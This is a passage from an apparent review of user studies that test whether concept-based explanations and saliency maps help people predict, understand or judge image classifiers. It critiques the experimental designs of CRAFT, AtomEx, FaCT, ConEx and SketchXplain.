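|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
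| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

ACE is the concept method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. The six rows between "None" and ACE are saliency methods. Four of them use gradients, the fifth is occlusion, which covers one region at a time, and the sixth is Grad-CAM, described earlier.

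In the husky task, concepts with maps beat the best saliency method by 12 points. People reached 90.6% in the first session, after five examples. Much of the lead depended on the maps, because concepts alone were only about 2 points better than Grad-CAM, and ACE was worse. The result supports combining concepts with locations more than it supports replacing one with the other.

On the leaves task, CRAFT scored 1.1 points higher than SmoothGrad, which is too small a lead to establish that it is better. CRAFT's 32 participants each answered 21 questions, so the standard error of its average would be about 1.3 points even if all the answers were independent. The paper reports a significant improvement in two of the three tasks, but the leaves scores are only evidence of an improvement over no explanation, not over the best saliency maps.

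In the fox task, people scored lower with eight of the nine explanations than with no explanation, and the same with the ninth, gradient saliency. With CRAFT, their accuracy was close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve if both answers were equally common. The explanations may have suggested a simple rule where the classifier had none, but the experiment can't confirm this.

In his 2024 thesis, Fel offers two hypotheses for why saliency maps are of little use in complex cases: the classifiers may reason too differently from people, or the maps may reveal too little. CRAFT addresses the second problem by adding concepts, but its failure on the foxes suggests that concepts aren't always enough.

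The comparison with saliency maps also has a design weakness, because the saliency results probably come from people recruited earlier. Fel and colleagues list new participants only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, with 22 to 32 people in each group. CRAFT's results also include eight other groups (six for saliency methods, one without explanations and one further control), the same number as in the 2021 study. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain small gaps, such as the one for leaves. They are unlikely to explain the husky result, because ACE's participants were recruited for the same study as CRAFT's and scored 23 points lower.

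### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Another way to test understanding is to ask people which features matter to a classifier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants about a classifier that distinguishes computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also made color and shape partly predictive of the class. They knew the right answers because they could change one attribute at a time and observe the classifier. Changing the legs' position flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for color and 3.9% for shape.

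Each participant saw one kind of explanation and rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. One group saw concepts extracted from the classifier's activations, each illustrated by example images with highlighted regions. Another saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered to change the prediction. The baseline group saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's output.

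The sorted pictures worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The concepts may have done worse because they were only weakly related to the classifier's output. The researchers extracted ten and showed the five most closely related to the output, but their correlations with it were only 0.21 to 0.34.

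The experiment had no saliency group, so it doesn't show whether concepts or saliency maps are better for finding biases. It would be difficult to separate the effects of color and shape with saliency maps, because both occupy the same pixels in these pictures.

### Predicting a vision transformer from a scorecard

A more recent prediction experiment tested whether people can apply an explicit rule. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) describe a vision transformer's decision about one class with a scorecard. Each recurring part, such as a bus's row of windows, earns points if it covers enough of the image, and the card accepts the image if the total reaches a threshold. Across 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the cards agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time, with equal weight given to the images the classifier accepted and those it rejected.

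Thirty people then studied three cards, for prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. Each card came with six solved examples, but participants weren't told the name of the class. After studying, they predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answers for eight new photographs per class.

Participants were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly. Their accuracy was 65.0% for beagles, 59.6% for buses and 56.7% for prairie chickens, and the last result was not significantly better than guessing. So a rule can match a classifier closely and still be hard for people to use. However, the photographs were harder than a random sample because the researchers chose to include many look-alikes.

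| Photographs | Number | Classifier's answer | Participants who answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 9 | Yes | 79% |
| Look-alikes the classifier accepts | 3 | Yes | 63% |
| Look-alikes only the card accepts | 3 | No | 70% |
| Look-alikes both reject | 6 | No | 47% |
| Other objects of the same kind | 3 | No | 54% |

The experiment had no group without scorecards, so it can't show that the cards helped. People could have worked out from the solved examples that the classifier was detecting school buses, then answered yes for every school bus. The experiment also had no group with saliency maps, so CRAFT's experiments remain the only ones described here that compare concepts with saliency maps by how well people predict a classifier's answers.

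### Whether people recognize the concepts

Fel and colleagues also ran a recognition test with 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. Participants saw five crops from images of the same class, four of which showed the same concept, and had to find the odd one out. The experts found it 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%, while guessing would give 20%. After CRAFT had split the concepts into finer ones, the rates rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was significant.

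In the FaCT study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a 5-point scale. The volunteers saw a sample drawn from 100 concepts in early layers and 100 in late layers, with ten images illustrating each concept. They also rated raw channels from the same kind of network, without knowing which were concepts and which were channels, and found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable.

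For each FaCT concept, some volunteers saw only the images, while others also saw maps of where the concept was detected. The maps raised the average rating of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points. The largest gains were for simple patterns that are hard to guess from whole photographs. The rating for upward-facing curves, for example, rose by 2.5 points.

The gain may be smaller than it looks. The published comparison covers concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less when people saw only the images. Some of these probably got low ratings by chance, and their ratings would tend to rise in another group even without maps. Chance matters because the 38 volunteers were split into ten groups of only about four people each. The study suggests that concept maps make some concepts easier to recognize, but it didn't test whether people understood any prediction.

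In the ConEx study, Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match concepts. Each question showed an image with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class. Participants picked the best match, said which candidates they recognized and named those in one or two words. Each person answered 15 questions, covering five ImageNet classes and three methods (ConEx, ACE and MCD). MCD also extracts concepts from activations.

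| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts people called recognizable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on all four measures. By these measures, a good concept gets similar names from different people and a different name from other concepts. The naming test probably favors ConEx, because ConEx builds its vocabulary from phrases. The match rates are also hard to compare with guessing, because participants could choose up to three candidates. If any correct pick counted, random picks could succeed up to 60% of the time.

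MCD's results show why it is risky to rely on people's own reports of what they recognize. People called 62% of MCD's concepts recognizable but matched only 34% correctly. They called fewer of ACE's concepts recognizable but matched more of them correctly.

The same participants rated ConEx's concept lists for ten classes on a 10-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the list fit the class. They rated no other method, so we can learn little from these ratings about how ConEx compares with alternatives. Neither ConEx study included saliency maps.

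### Sketches, saliency maps and medical images

*SketchXplain* turns concepts into a line drawing that emphasizes the strokes relevant to the prediction. Using a classifier that recognized six facial expressions, Wencan Zhang, Mario Michelessa and colleagues compared these sketches with saliency maps, simple outlines, ordinary AI-drawn sketches and the original photographs. Of 466 people recruited online, 176 passed the screening test. In each of 72 trials, they saw one picture for a fraction of a second, then named the expression and the facial movements behind it, such as a raised eyebrow.

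Saliency maps did worst, and longer viewing didn't help people recognize the expression from them. When the picture appeared for longer than 33 milliseconds, people identified more of the facial movements from SketchXplain's drawings than from any other explanation. But the saliency maps appeared without the photograph, so people saw only colored blobs. The maps were much more useful when overlaid on the photograph, although people still identified fewer facial movements from them than from the drawings.

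The test measures how well a picture conveys an expression, not how well people understand the classifier. When shown for 33 milliseconds, the simple outlines conveyed expressions better than the photographs, even though the outlines only trace the face and contain no information about the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that they asked people to read the expression, not to predict the classifier's answer. They didn't test written lists of concepts.

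The evidence on medical images is weaker. Ten people without clinical training looked at photographs of skin lesions with different explanations overlaid and thought aloud as they judged whether each lesion was melanoma. They had learned four warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven color and a large diameter. One participant said saliency maps blurred the border, and also mistook the uneven gray of a masked photograph for uneven color in the lesion. Participants found the sketches easier to relate to the warning signs, but one said the more complex lines took time to understand.

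The researchers conclude that the sketches better support diagnosis by laypeople. However, they analyzed what participants said and didn't report how many diagnoses were correct with each explanation, so an explanation that people find more comfortable could still lead to more mistakes.

### What a fairer comparison would need

In all of these studies, the researchers tested something they had designed themselves. Even in the study with the negative result for concepts, Sixt and colleagues had created the grid of sorted pictures that beat concepts. This doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers know best how to present their own method and choose the tasks for testing it.

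The choice of classes also matters. CRAFT's results range from a large advantage to a loss across three tasks, so a study that included only huskies and wolves would have been misleading. All three tasks had only two possible answers, so they don't show whether a concept list helps people predict a classifier with 1,000 classes.

A fairer experiment would randomly assign people from one pool to four groups: no explanation, a saliency map, a concept list, and a concept list with maps. It would test them on randomly chosen classes and include predictions that the classifier got wrong. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the maps add to the concept list. CRAFT's husky result suggests they could add a lot.

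Such experiments are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) proposes replacing the participants with language models that try to predict a classifier's output from its concept explanations. The paper says no previous work had tested concept explanations by simulatability, but CRAFT's experiments had. Language models might succeed where people fail. For example, a model could easily add up the points on a scorecard, while people with such cards were right only 60% of the time.

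### Do concepts make people trust wrong predictions?

People may accept a wrong prediction because a list of concepts such as "red throat, long bill, green back" sounds like a reason for it. A heatmap that highlights the bird might have a similar effect. Fel and colleagues warn that saliency maps can seem helpful when they are wrong, and acknowledge that loosely defined concepts can also encourage people to see what they expect.

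The scorecard experiment provides indirect evidence. When the classifier rejected a look-alike, people answered yes 70% of the time if the scorecard had wrongly accepted it, but only 47% of the time if the scorecard had also rejected it. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that people followed the scorecard instead of the classifier. They may be right, but the 70% comes from only three photographs, which might also have looked more like the target class than the others did.

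People's confidence was also barely correlated with their accuracy (0.07). With 30 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Average confidence was low, at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that these explanations didn't make people overconfident.

In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants which attributes mattered to the classifier instead of whether they trusted it.

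Explanations can also give people false expectations about what would change a prediction. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) replaced a part of the image with a flat average color and measured how much evidence part-based vision transformers still assigned to it. Existing models kept 75% to 95% of the evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. For example, a person who believed an explanation based on a wing would wrongly expect the wing's evidence to disappear when the wing was covered.

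None of these studies measures whether concept lists make people accept more wrong predictions than saliency maps do. *SketchXplain* states that its study didn't test whether people could spot the classifier's errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues found that plausible explanations led judges to reject fewer wrong answers, but the judges were multimodal models, not people.

Two experiments test how people judge concept explanations. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants see an image that an AI system has classified as dangerous or not dangerous and say whether the decision is correct. They then see images illustrating the concept, which match the classified image in some features and differ in others. After seeing these, they rate the system's performance from 0 to 100. Each of the 64 combinations of image and concept appears once with each decision, so the researchers can separate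 the effect of the concept from that of the decision. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) uses a similar order, with 60 trials and five types of concept. Because participants judge the decision before they see the concept, both experiments can show how an explanation changes people's opinion of a system, but not whether it persuades them to accept a wrong decision.
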